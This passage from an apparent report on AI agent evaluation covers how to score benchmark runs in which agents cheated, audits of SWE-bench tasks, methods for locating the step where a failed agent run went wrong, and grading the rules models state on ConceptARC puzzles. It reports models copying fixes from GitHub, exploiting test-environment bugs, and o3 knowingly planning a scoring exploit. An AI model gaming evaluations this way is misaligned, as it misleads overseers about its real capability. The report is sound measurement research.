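The failure rule gives the lowest score and the success rule gives the highest. In Cursor's tests, Opus 4.8 Max passed 87.1% of the tasks. If the audited runs are the ones behind that score, looked-up passes make up 0.871 × 0.63 ≈ 54.9% of all runs, and the remaining passes make up 32.2%. The score would then be 32% under the failure rule, 0.322 / (1 − 0.549) ≈ 71% under the discard rule, and 87% under the success rule.

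Cursor also reran the benchmark with the project history removed and almost all internet access blocked, and the model scored 73.0%. The failure rule would therefore have understated its ability by about 41 points. The discard rule came close, but partly by luck. It assumes that the agent would do as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the rest, which is unlikely if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck. The calculation also discards only passes. Discarding any failed runs in which the agent looked something up would be more consistent, and would raise the figure above 71%.

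Dan and colleagues report a similar result. One model copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When GitHub was blocked, it still passed 237 of them (68%). It may have failed some of the other 114 by chance on the second attempt. But in a separate repair project they describe, blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, a difference probably too large to be explained by chance alone.

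Rerunning the tasks with the shortcut blocked is therefore better than any of the three rules. However, blocking the internet may also remove help that an agent could legitimately use, and it does not stop the model from using solutions it memorised in training.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the choice of scoring rule changed the result more than twentyfold. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the horizon from how consistently the model completes them.

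METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

| Rule for cheating runs | What the evaluator assumes | Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The agent could not have done the task honestly | 32% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
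| Discard | It would have done as well as on its other runs | 71% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Success | Getting the result by cheating shows the ability | 87% | Over 270 hours |
| Run again with the shortcut closed | The new conditions are a fair test | 73% | – |

METR called none of its three estimates robust. Its standard method counts cheating runs as failures, but with this much cheating the result depends heavily on which runs METR detects and how it treats them. Discarding those runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating a long horizon, and the upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes produced an estimate far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. METR also believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats,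 so other instructions might have led to a different estimate even under the same scoring rule.

The intervals in the table don't include uncertainty about which rule to use. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only that estimate and its interval would not know that another defensible rule gives 71 hours.

They also don't cover cheating that nobody noticed. In 2025, METR compared two ways of finding it on the same set of runs: inspecting unusually high scores, and having a language model read the logs. The model found four cases and inspection found three, including two that the model also found. If the methods miss cases independently, a standard estimate of the total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found. The counts are too small for that estimate to be reliable, but each method missed at least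 one case that the other found. Both also raised many false alarms, so people had to review the flagged runs. Some cases were unclear even after review. In some runs the agent tried to read an answer file that didn't exist, and METR counted this as cheating while admitting that it might not be.

METR still used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to assess risk. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This approach is reasonable when a decision doesn't require a precise score, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on evidence other than the time horizon.

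### The SWE-bench audits

A faulty task affects every system that attempts it, so the evaluator has to correct the benchmark as well as the individual runs. OpenAI published two benchmark audits in 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a set of 500 programming problems that engineers had already screened for faults in 2024. The auditors selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

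At least 59.4% of the 138 problems (about 82) were flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict, requiring details that the problem didn't mention. For example, one test required a function with a particular name, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that a good model struggled with. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full 500, and the other 362 may contain more. If all 362 are sound, an agent that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

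The choice of problems also meant the audit mainly found scores that were too low. To look for memorised solutions, OpenAI had one model question three others about the problems, and all three could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It is less clear how much memorisation raises scores. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, asked GPT-4.1 which files a repair would change. With three guesses, it succeeded on 71% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 61% of similar bugs from the same projects. But the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 points, so the test couldn't establish an advantage on the benchmark problems, at least for this older model.

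OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and flagged 286. Investigator agents then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

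This audit did find tasks that were too easy to pass. The engineers named weak tests, which accept incomplete solutions, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults in those tasks.

OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so a second opinion is useful. Dan and colleagues provide one, and several of them work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, for a total of 66%, far above OpenAI's estimate. For 223 of the repaired tasks, they changed only the grading files, often just to stop the grader from running irrelevant tests. Without those, the total is 257 tasks, or 35%, which is close to the engineers' figure in OpenAI's audit, though the two lists may contain different tasks.

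Their method of repairing tasks is worth copying. They never changed a hidden test to fit an instruction, and they usually discarded a task if the fault lay in its tests. When they revised an instruction after confirming a fault, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a new solution from the revised text. They kept the revision only if this solution passed. A pass shows that the instruction contains enough information, but not that it avoids giving too much away. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, so the corrected benchmark can no longer rank the best systems, though it can still expose faults in weaker ones.

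### Is a win still a win?

Kirgis and colleagues defend correcting scores for cheating on the grounds that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in practice, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may disappear after a small change. They are replying to the objection that if an agent gets the right result by an unforeseen route, the evaluator shouldn't dictate how it should have worked.

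Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, another benchmark of old bugs, support this reply. Under normal conditions, Opus 4.8 Max scored 91.2% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 76.3%, a difference of about 15 points. With lookup blocked, they scored 82.0% and 76.1%, a difference of about 6 points. A company that wanted an agent for new bugs and relied on the normal scores would have expected more than twice the improvement measured with lookup blocked.

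The objection holds when the same route will be available in real use and the user would accept it. Someone who wants an existing repair copied into an older version of a program would be glad if the agent found it online. Jain agrees that open access may be part of the task when the evaluation is about using the surrounding context of a real codebase. The objection also holds for unexpected solutions that break no rules, such as those rejected by the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified.

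An agent that breaks the rules is a different case, especially if it can recognise that it is doing so. After o3 planned to exploit the scoring of one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently described its approach as acceptable.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities need more care, because a real attacker has no reason to follow the benchmark's rules. In a test of whether a system can break into a computer, an unplanned way in still counts, but copying the answer from a published walkthrough doesn't, because it would not help against a new target. The failure rule is risky here too, since the reruns on SWE-Bench Pro show that an agent can often solve a task honestly after first solving it by cheating. An evaluator who wants to avoid underestimating a danger should report the higher estimates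 as well, but should not treat 270 hours as a measurement of research ability, since part of it may come from the model's skill at finding hidden answers.

### What a corrected report should disclose

Readers need enough information to recalculate the score if they disagree with the correction. A corrected report should therefore include:

- the original and corrected scores, with separate counts of unearned passes and undeserved failures
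- the rule for cheating runs, the score under each alternative rule, and the result of any rerun
- how the evaluator chose which runs and tasks to check, who checked them, how often they disagreed, and what nobody checked
- the conditions of the test, including internet access, available project history and the exact prompts, since Cursor saw more attempts to cheat when it told the model to keep working without stopping
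- the benchmark version, the reason for each changed or discarded task, and the grade of every run
- any influence the developer had over the evaluation or the report. METR, for example, disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post, and added that this had not changed its conclusions.

The report should also separate leaks that could have happened from leaks that did. Yang and colleagues examined nine set-ups on Princeton's agent leaderboard for three kinds of leak: through training data, through lookup during the run, and through the prompts or scaffold. They could not rule out a leak in any of the 27 combinations of set-up and leak type, but they confirmed a leak in only four set-ups.

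For Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro, a short version might read: "The model scored 87.1% with open internet access and 73.0% with lookup blocked. An LLM judge found that 63% of the passes under open access contained a retrieved fix. We did not test for memorised solutions, and about 30% of the tasks were judged broken in a later audit."

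## Finding the step where a failed run went wrong

A corrected score gives a fairer count of failures, but a developer repairing the agent also needs to know where each failed run went wrong. Failure attribution means identifying the step, component or agent that caused the failure. This can be hard because the failure may become visible many steps after its cause. An agent might misread a number at step 10, use it in a calculation at step 30 and give a wrong answer at step 60, with nothing in the log to mark step 10 as unusual.

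### The first error and the decisive error

An evaluator can look for the first error, which is the earliest step where the agent did something wrong, or the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. These are often the same step, but they differ when the agent makes a mistake and later corrects it before going wrong again.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the decisive error formally. Let τ be a run and Z(τ) its result, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Suppose that agent i made a mistake at step t. Keep everything before step t, replace the mistake with a correct action, and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the new run τ^(i,t). Then

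Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0, otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have made the failed run succeed (Δ(i,t) = 1). If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause. This definition is counterfactual, so annotators usually have to imagine the corrected run.

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters which step one chooses to look for. Its example comes from Magentic-One, in which an agent called Orchestrator directs other agents that browse the web or handle files. The original annotators blamed step 3, where the browsing agent, WebSurfer, could not reliably open the documents it needed. But Orchestrator detected the problem and switched to the file-handling agent, FileSurfer, which downloaded a PDF. At step 33, FileSurfer tried to read the PDF from a path that didn't exist, and the run never recovered.

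Barke and colleagues therefore labelled step 33 as the cause. After the switch, the agents had the file and could still have answered the question, so the trouble at step 3 doesn't explain their failure. A developer who trusted the original label would work on web access and leave the file-path problem unfixed.

The counterfactual definition doesn't clearly rule out step 3, however. If WebSurfer had opened the documents straight away, Orchestrator might never have needed FileSurfer. Zhang and colleagues also let annotators assume that the agents act correctly after the correction. On that assumption, correcting the first mistake will nearly always make the run succeed, because the later mistakes disappear too, so the decisive error is nearly always the first error. Barke and colleagues instead target the first failure from which the agent does not recover. This is easier to apply because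 annotators can see in the log whether the agent recovered.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a benchmark for automated failure attribution. It contains 184 logs of failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on questions from two benchmarks for general-purpose assistants. A program assembled most of these systems, one for each question, and their 126 logs (the "short logs" below) have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs (the "long logs") come from Magentic-One and have between 5 and 130 steps.

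Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, and wrote down the reason. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. When an agent had failed to find something on the web, for example, they had to visit the sites themselves to see whether the information was there.

The researchers then tested three procedures, with GPT-4o as the judge:

- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
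- **Step by step.** The judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

The table shows how often each procedure agreed with the human label when the judge also had the correct answer to the original question.

| Procedure (GPT-4o) | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
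|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

The best procedure named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, averaged over both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer. Without the answer, all three procedures did worse than random guessing at finding the step in the short logs.

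A judge that reads the whole log at once is the most accurate at naming the agent responsible for the failure but the least accurate at naming the step. Identifying the agent requires comparing how several agents behaved over the whole run, which is difficult if the judge must decide before seeing the consequences. Naming the step means picking out one detail, which is harder for language models in a long text. Reading all at once still often finds roughly the right part of the log. On the long logs, it came within five steps of the labeled step 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for reading step by step.

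Reading step by step has a different weakness, because one false alarm ends the search. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and the error is at step 40, the judge has a 0.95³⁹ ≈ 14% chance of reaching it without a false alarm. In practice, all three procedures found almost no decisive steps in the longest logs.

Combining procedures helps somewhat. When the judge first read the whole log to identify the agent at fault, then checked only that agent's actions one by one, it found the step in 12.3% of the long logs. This took about 149,000 tokens, compared with 88,000 for the step-by-step procedure alone.

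Newer models do much better with simple prompts. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short logs it received, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the long ones. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, in which a single log would change Claude's score by almost 4 points.

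### Checking constraints

The newer methods mostly give the judge more information than the raw log. In AgentRx, Barke and colleagues' method, a language model first writes constraints based on the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and an assertion that must then hold. For example, if a shopping agent looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirt options, a constraint requires that number to match the count of options in the tool's response. Code checks the constraints that concern structured data, and a language model checks the rest. The judge receives a list of violations with the evidence for each, then chooses the critical step and one of nine categories of cause.

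With GPT-5 as the judge, this raised step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7% on 39 failed runs of τ-Bench's retail tasks. On 44 Magentic-One runs, accuracy rose by only about 4 points. Barke and colleagues report a 75% average improvement over an adapted Who&When prompt, but the gain over the same GPT-5 judge without constraints is much smaller.

A true violation can also mislead the judge if it is only a consequence of the real cause. In one run, Orchestrator planned as if a PDF had downloaded when it had not. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked a request. AgentRx's evidence pointed to the block, and the judge named the filter as the cause.

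### Tracing how an error spreads

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents DeFA, a method that addresses this confusion between causes and consequences. A language model first draws a graph of the run in which each step is a node and each link shows that a later step used something from an earlier one, such as an instruction or a retrieved value. The model then picks out suspicious steps and traces where their content came from and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected it. Finally, for each plausible cause, a judge considers whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether doing so would have prevented the failure. For long logs, the model works on one segment at a time, with summaries of the others.

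One Who&When run involves counting the films that appear in two rankings. At step 12, WebSurfer retrieves a table with the domestic ranking. At step 16, an agent called Assistant uses the table to compare the rankings, and at step 19 the system outputs the answer, five. The correct answer is six. DeFA links the steps as 12 → 16 → 19, and the counterfactual definition can be applied to each of them:

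- At step 12 there is nothing to correct. The table is right, with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it.
- At step 16, Assistant puts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten and leaves out *Demon Slayer*. With the right film the count would be six, so this mistake is decisive.
- At step 19, changing the answer to six would also make the run succeed, so Δ = 1 here as well. But this step only passes on the count from step 16.

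Step 16 is the earliest step that qualifies, and DeFA and the human annotators also chose it. A judge that looked only at the final answer might have blamed step 19, and the developer would then have checked how the system writes its answers and found nothing wrong.

Deng and colleagues tested whether the links that show how errors spread help DeFA find the labelled step. With GLM-5.2 as the judge, DeFA found it in 52.7% of all Who&When logs. When they removed the links but kept the same list of steps, accuracy fell to 40.2%. DeFA did worse on long runs, finding the labelled step in only 17.2% of logs with 33 to 130 steps.

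### Checking for known kinds of failure

AgentScope, from *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), also turns the log into a graph, called a "behavioural abstraction", whose nodes summarise the purpose, reasoning, action and result of each step. It then runs a separate check for each of ten kinds of failure, such as stopping too early or looping. To detect a mismatched action, for instance, a language model checks whether a tool call fits the purpose of the preceding step. AgentScope keeps every candidate until a final judge, which is given the full run, selects the one that best explains the failure.

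Whether AgentScope improves on reading a log step by step depends on the judge model. On Who&When's short logs, GPT-4o found the right step 31.7% of the time with AgentScope and 23.0% when reading step by step. GPT-5.1 did no better with AgentScope (25.4%) than when reading step by step (26.2%). Bi and colleagues found that many of GPT-5.1's choices were later steps in the same chain of errors, whereas Who&When generally labels the first mistake. Part of the apparent failure is therefore a disagreement about which step to identify.

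AgentScope did far better than the simple procedures on AgentErrata, a set of 303 logs that Bi and colleagues made by inserting faults into successful runs. This comparison probably favours AgentScope because the inserted faults follow the same list of failure types as its checks.

### Searching the log again

Some logs are too long for a judge to read properly at once. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), Raj, Lee and colleagues argue that judges often settle on a plausible cause before reading important evidence. Their method, Continual Search, gives the judge tools to open parts of the log. After its first diagnosis, the judge receives up to three more prompts to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hasn't examined. A control group of judges received prompts that only told them to reconsider.

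The researchers tested this on 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens, where the judge had to classify the first consequential error. Opus 4.8's F1 score rose from 0.471 to 0.608 with Continual Search, but to just 0.479 when it only reconsidered. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 under both conditions, so for that model the instruction to search added no improvement over reconsidering.

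The extra prompts lowered GPT-5.5's score on Who&When's short logs from 0.516 to 0.437. The judge had already read almost everything, so the prompts mainly pressured it to change its answer. An evaluator should ask for another search only if a substantial part of the log is still unread.

### How accurate the methods are now

The table gives step accuracy for the methods that name a step. The last column gives the same judge model's best result with a simple procedure, without the graph or constraints.

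| Method | Tested by | Judge model | Dataset | Right step | Simple procedure, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRx | Barke and colleagues | GPT-5 | τ-Bench retail, 39 runs | 42.7% | 31.6% |
| AgentRx | Barke and colleagues | GPT-5 | Magentic-One, 44 runs | 36.4% | 32.6% |
| DeFA | Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Who&When, all 184 logs | 52.7% | 31.5% |
| DeFA | Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, 300 text logs | 80.3% | 69.7% |
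| AgentScope | Bi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Who&When, short logs | 38.1% | 36.5% |
| AgentScope | Bi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Who&When, long logs | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| AgentScope | Bi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | AgentErrata, 303 logs | 33.3% | 17.8% |

The 80.3% is less impressive than it looks. Who&When Pro is a newer dataset with runs that average only 7.5 steps and errors that researchers inserted deliberately. Reading the whole log is enough to find 69.7% of the errors.

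It is also unclear how much these methods would help the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Terra with a simple prompt did about as well on short Who&When logs as DeFA did on the whole dataset with GLM-5.2. The results aren't directly comparable because the test sets differ, but an evaluator should try a strong model with a simple prompt before building anything more complex.

### What a judge detects but doesn't report

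A judge that names the wrong step may still contain some internal information about the right one. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise the failing step from a model's activations. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, a probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were correct in at most 14.3%.

The researchers then tried to make the model use this information. Some attention heads, the components that determine which parts of a text the model draws on, attend mainly to the failing step. They used a vote among these heads to select a step and added the result to the heads that most influence the answer. This raised Qwen's accuracy to 30.2%.

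This suggests that better prompts or training could improve small judges. But the probe learned from labelled logs, which the prompted model did not have, so it may partly have learned patterns in the benchmark, such as where errors tend to occur. The experiments covered models of up to 7 billion parameters, and larger models may not have the same gap.

### Disputed labels and several causes

All these accuracies measure agreement with human labels, which are uncertain. The three Who&When experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled them by discussion. Barke and colleagues report better agreement, with an average κ of 0.89 between pairs of annotators on 30 runs (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). That shows that one team applied its own definition consistently, but two teams can still choose steps 3 and 33 in the same log. If the Who&When label is step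 3, a judge that argues well for step 33 gets no credit.

Many runs also contain several errors. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in their 44 Magentic-One runs, almost seven per run. If two errors are each enough to ruin the result, correcting one may not save the run. Suppose a travel agent books a flight for the wrong date at step 5 and the wrong hotel at step 20. Correcting either one alone still leaves a wrong booking. Annotators who assume that everything after a correction goes well would name step 5 as the cause, but a developer who fixes only that problem will still get failed bookings.

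Reporting both errors would be more useful in such a case. Scoring can allow for some of this ambiguity, and Who&When Pro accepts more than one answer for some of its logs.

### Rerunning from a corrected step

An evaluator can test a suspected cause by correcting the step and letting the agent continue from there. In *HPFA* (2026), Zhu, Lai and colleagues build this test into their definition of the root cause:

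k = min{ j : some replacement for step j makes the rerun succeed }

The agent regenerates all the later steps, so we don't have to assume that it will act correctly. But an agent that sometimes succeeds at the task may succeed by chance when restarted from step 1, whatever was wrong in the original run, and step 1 would then count as the error under this definition.

As with the refusal reruns, the evaluator needs a comparison group, which in this case is a set of reruns from the same point without the correction. Suppose the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 reruns with the corrected step and in 3 of 10 without it. The correction then raises the success rate by roughly 50 percentage points. A single successful rerun would have shown very little. The corrected step also must not include information the agent couldn't have known at the time. If it includes the final answer, almost any step will look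 decisive.

Testing every step this way takes a lot of compute. In a 50-step run, restarting once from each step means generating 49 + 48 + … + 0 = 1,225 new steps. Five reruns per step bring this to 6,125, the equivalent of more than 120 full runs, and repeating the reruns without corrections for comparison doubles that. The evaluator must also restore the files, databases and web pages to their state at each step, which may be impossible if the agent used live websites.

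Zhu and colleagues rerun fewer steps by comparing the failed run with a successful run of the same task by the same model. A language model matches equivalent steps in the two runs and records which steps depend on which. The search then works backwards from the successful result to a point that both runs share, and reruns only the steps where the failed run departs from the successful one. They developed the method for mathematics and coding, where a program can check each new answer. It can't help with tasks the agent always fails, because there is no successful run to compare.

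### When to act on an attribution

An evaluator can act on an automated attribution when it is easy to confirm, whether it identifies a faulty step or a fault in the benchmark itself. In the film example, anyone can compare the table at step 12 with Assistant's list at step 16 in a minute or two. With Continual Search, Opus 4.8 found half of the benchmark faults among the 50 long runs, with no false alarms.

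Acting on unconfirmed attributions is reasonable if a later test will show whether the change helped. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to rewrite the written instructions of agents that edit spreadsheets. On 100 new tasks, the agents scored 6 to 15 points higher than with instructions based on the original pipeline's analysis. Some of the diagnoses were presumably wrong, but the scores on the new tasks measured the combined effect of the changes.

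Attributions can also be good enough in aggregate when individual ones are unreliable. All three of the 2025 procedures correctly identified WebSurfer as the agent responsible for the most failures in Magentic-One. Aggregating works only if the judge's mistakes aren't all biased in the same direction. On τ-Bench, a GPT-5 judge without the constraint evidence used "failure to follow instructions or the plan" as a catch-all, and more logs would not have corrected that. The evaluator therefore needs to compare a sample of the judge's labels with human ones, as for any other rubric.

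For a single long run, the attribution is only a starting point for a human reader, especially if someone plans to use it to assign blame or change a score. The log may not even contain the real cause, because many commercial models don't reveal their full reasoning. The attribution can still save time. With GLM-5.2, DeFA came within three steps of the labeled step in 71.7% of Who&When logs, so a reader can start with the suspect step and the three on either side instead of the whole log. They should check where the suspect step got its information, and keep reading if the agent later recovered.

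## Grading the stated reason alongside the answer

In many evaluations, the system only receives a question and returns an answer, so the evaluator has no sequence of steps to check for errors. The evaluator can still ask for the reason behind the answer and grade the two separately. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with three AI models on a set of visual puzzles. They found that the answer score overestimated the models' abstract reasoning when the puzzles were given as text and underestimated it when they were given as images.

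### Puzzles with a hidden rule

The puzzles come from ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, called demonstrations. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid contains several coloured objects, and the second is the same grid without the top and bottom objects.

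ConceptARC is a simpler test modeled on ARC, François Chollet's test of abstract reasoning. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 10 puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 tasks. Moskvichev and colleagues designed the puzzles to be easy for people but to use each concept in widely different ways, so that solving most of a concept's puzzles would be good evidence of understanding it.

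People see the grids as pictures, but models usually receive them as text, with each colour written as a number from 0 to 9. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so it shouldn't matter that one colour has a higher number than another.

### Two grades for each task

Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with both text and images. For each task, the model had to return the finished grid and state the rule behind it in ordinary language. The grid counted as correct only if it matched the answer key exactly. One researcher then classified the rule by comparing it with the puzzle designers' rule, and a second reviewed the decision.

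A rule is correct-intended if it works on all the demonstrations and captures the designers' idea. It is correct-unintended if it works on the demonstrations for some other reason, and incorrect if it doesn't work on all of them. The puzzle with the top and bottom objects produced one or more of each:

| Solver | Rule, in short | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
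| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, and keep those in between | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule works on the demonstrations only because the top and bottom objects happen to come first in its ordering. Gemini gave a wrong answer on the test grid.

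An unintended rule can also lead to the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule doesn't depend on position, but it gave the correct grid, so an evaluator who checked only the grid would have counted it as a success.

The method assumes that the stated rule is related to the answer. Beger and colleagues compared the two and found that the answer grid, right or wrong, followed from the rule in more than 90% of cases. The rule and the grid are therefore usually consistent, but it takes other tests to establish that the model used the rule to produce the grid.

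### Errors in opposite directions

The next table sorts o3's results by both grades. The model could run Python code in these tests. The counts are calculated from the percentages Beger and colleagues published.

| o3 with tools, 480 tasks | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, right answer | 264 | 76 | 23 | 0 | 363 |
| Text, wrong answer | 11 | 61 | 42 | 3 | 117 |
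| Images, right answer | 98 | 27 | 15 | 0 | 140 |
| Images, wrong answer | 94 | 62 | 156 | 28 | 340 |

With text, o3 scored 75.6%, slightly above the 73% people scored on their first attempt. But o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 99 of its 363 correct answers (27%), compared with about 7% for people. In total, o3 stated the intended rule on 275 tasks (57.3%), so its score overstated how often it found that rule by about 18 percentage points.

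With images, the error goes the other way. o3 stated the intended rule on 192 tasks (40.0%) but produced the right grid on only 140 (29.2%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95% interval of 6 to 16 points. The main obstacle seems to have been perception, as o3 made a visual error, such as misjudging the size of the grid, on about half of the image tasks. As with the infants who dropped their toys, a low score for this reason understates what the model worked out.

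The 94 wrong answers that came with an intended rule call for some caution, because stating a rule is easier than carrying it out. A sentence can leave out details that a grid must get right. These cases show that o3 often recognised the idea, but it would still be unreliable for a user who needs finished grids.

Grading the stated rules also changes how the models compare. With text and tools, Gemini answered 60.4% of tasks correctly and Claude 55.0%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini stated the intended rule on 46.0% of tasks and Claude on 57.5%. Claude therefore found the intended rule about as often as o3, although its score for correct answers was about 20 points lower. Part of that gap came from formatting, because Claude sometimes wrote its grid in a form the grader didn't accept. Counting those grids would raise its score to 59.2%.

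### Limits of the comparison

The 7% figure for people is less certain than it looks, because about 19% of the human rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. The 7% figure includes none of these as unintended or incorrect. Leaving them out raises it to 9%, and making the extreme assumption that all of them were unintended or incorrect raises it to 26%, almost the same as o3's.

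People also saw the puzzles only as images. People given rows of numbers might look for patterns in the numbers too, but nobody has tested this. On images alone, where o3 can be compared with people, 42 of its 140 correct answers (30%) still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, so the text format can't be the whole explanation. However, some of those rules may come from misreading the picture.

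Classifying the rules requires judgement, so four raters independently classified the same 192 rules. Pairs of raters agreed on 84.8% of them on average, with a mean κ of 0.70. This is probably enough agreement to support a difference as large as 27% versus 7%, but not a difference of a few percentage points between two models.

A model may also give a different rule when it gets the same task again. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 tasks with text, and the rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. The overall rate of each class hardly changed between runs. An evaluator can therefore use the method to estimate how often a model relies on unintended rules, but a single label is weak evidence of how the model will approach the same task next time.

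The three models date from 2025, so their percentages don't describe current systems. The same procedure applies to newer models, although human classification would be hard to scale to many more tasks.

### Is an unintended rule a defect?

A few demonstrations always fit more than one rule, so it is reasonable to ask why the rule the designers chose should count as the better one. Beger and colleagues accept part of this objection. They do not call unintended rules incorrect, and they note that unfamiliar ways of reasoning can be valuable in science, such as by finding patterns in protein sequences that people would miss.

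The argument on the other side is that the intended rules keep working in cases where the others fail. The table above allows a rough check. With text, o3 got the right grid on 264 of 275 tasks (96%) when it stated an intended rule, but on only 76 of 137 (55%) when it stated an unintended one, even though the unintended rules also fitted every demonstration. Its grids followed from its rules 98% of the time, so most of those failures probably came from the rules themselves and not from mistakes in applying them.

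Testing on more grids will not always expose the problem. In one puzzle, shapes overlap as if in a stack, and the solver must identify the one at the bottom. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, because a partly covered shape has fewer visible cells. This rule works on the demonstrations and all of the puzzle's test grids, but it would fail on a similar puzzle in which the bottom shape was not the sparsest.

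Whether an unintended rule is a defect therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a system can complete these 480 tasks, all 363 correct answers count. But people usually use ARC scores to argue that a system can form humanlike abstractions and apply them to new situations. For that claim, an unintended rule is a defect in the evidence even when the answer is right.

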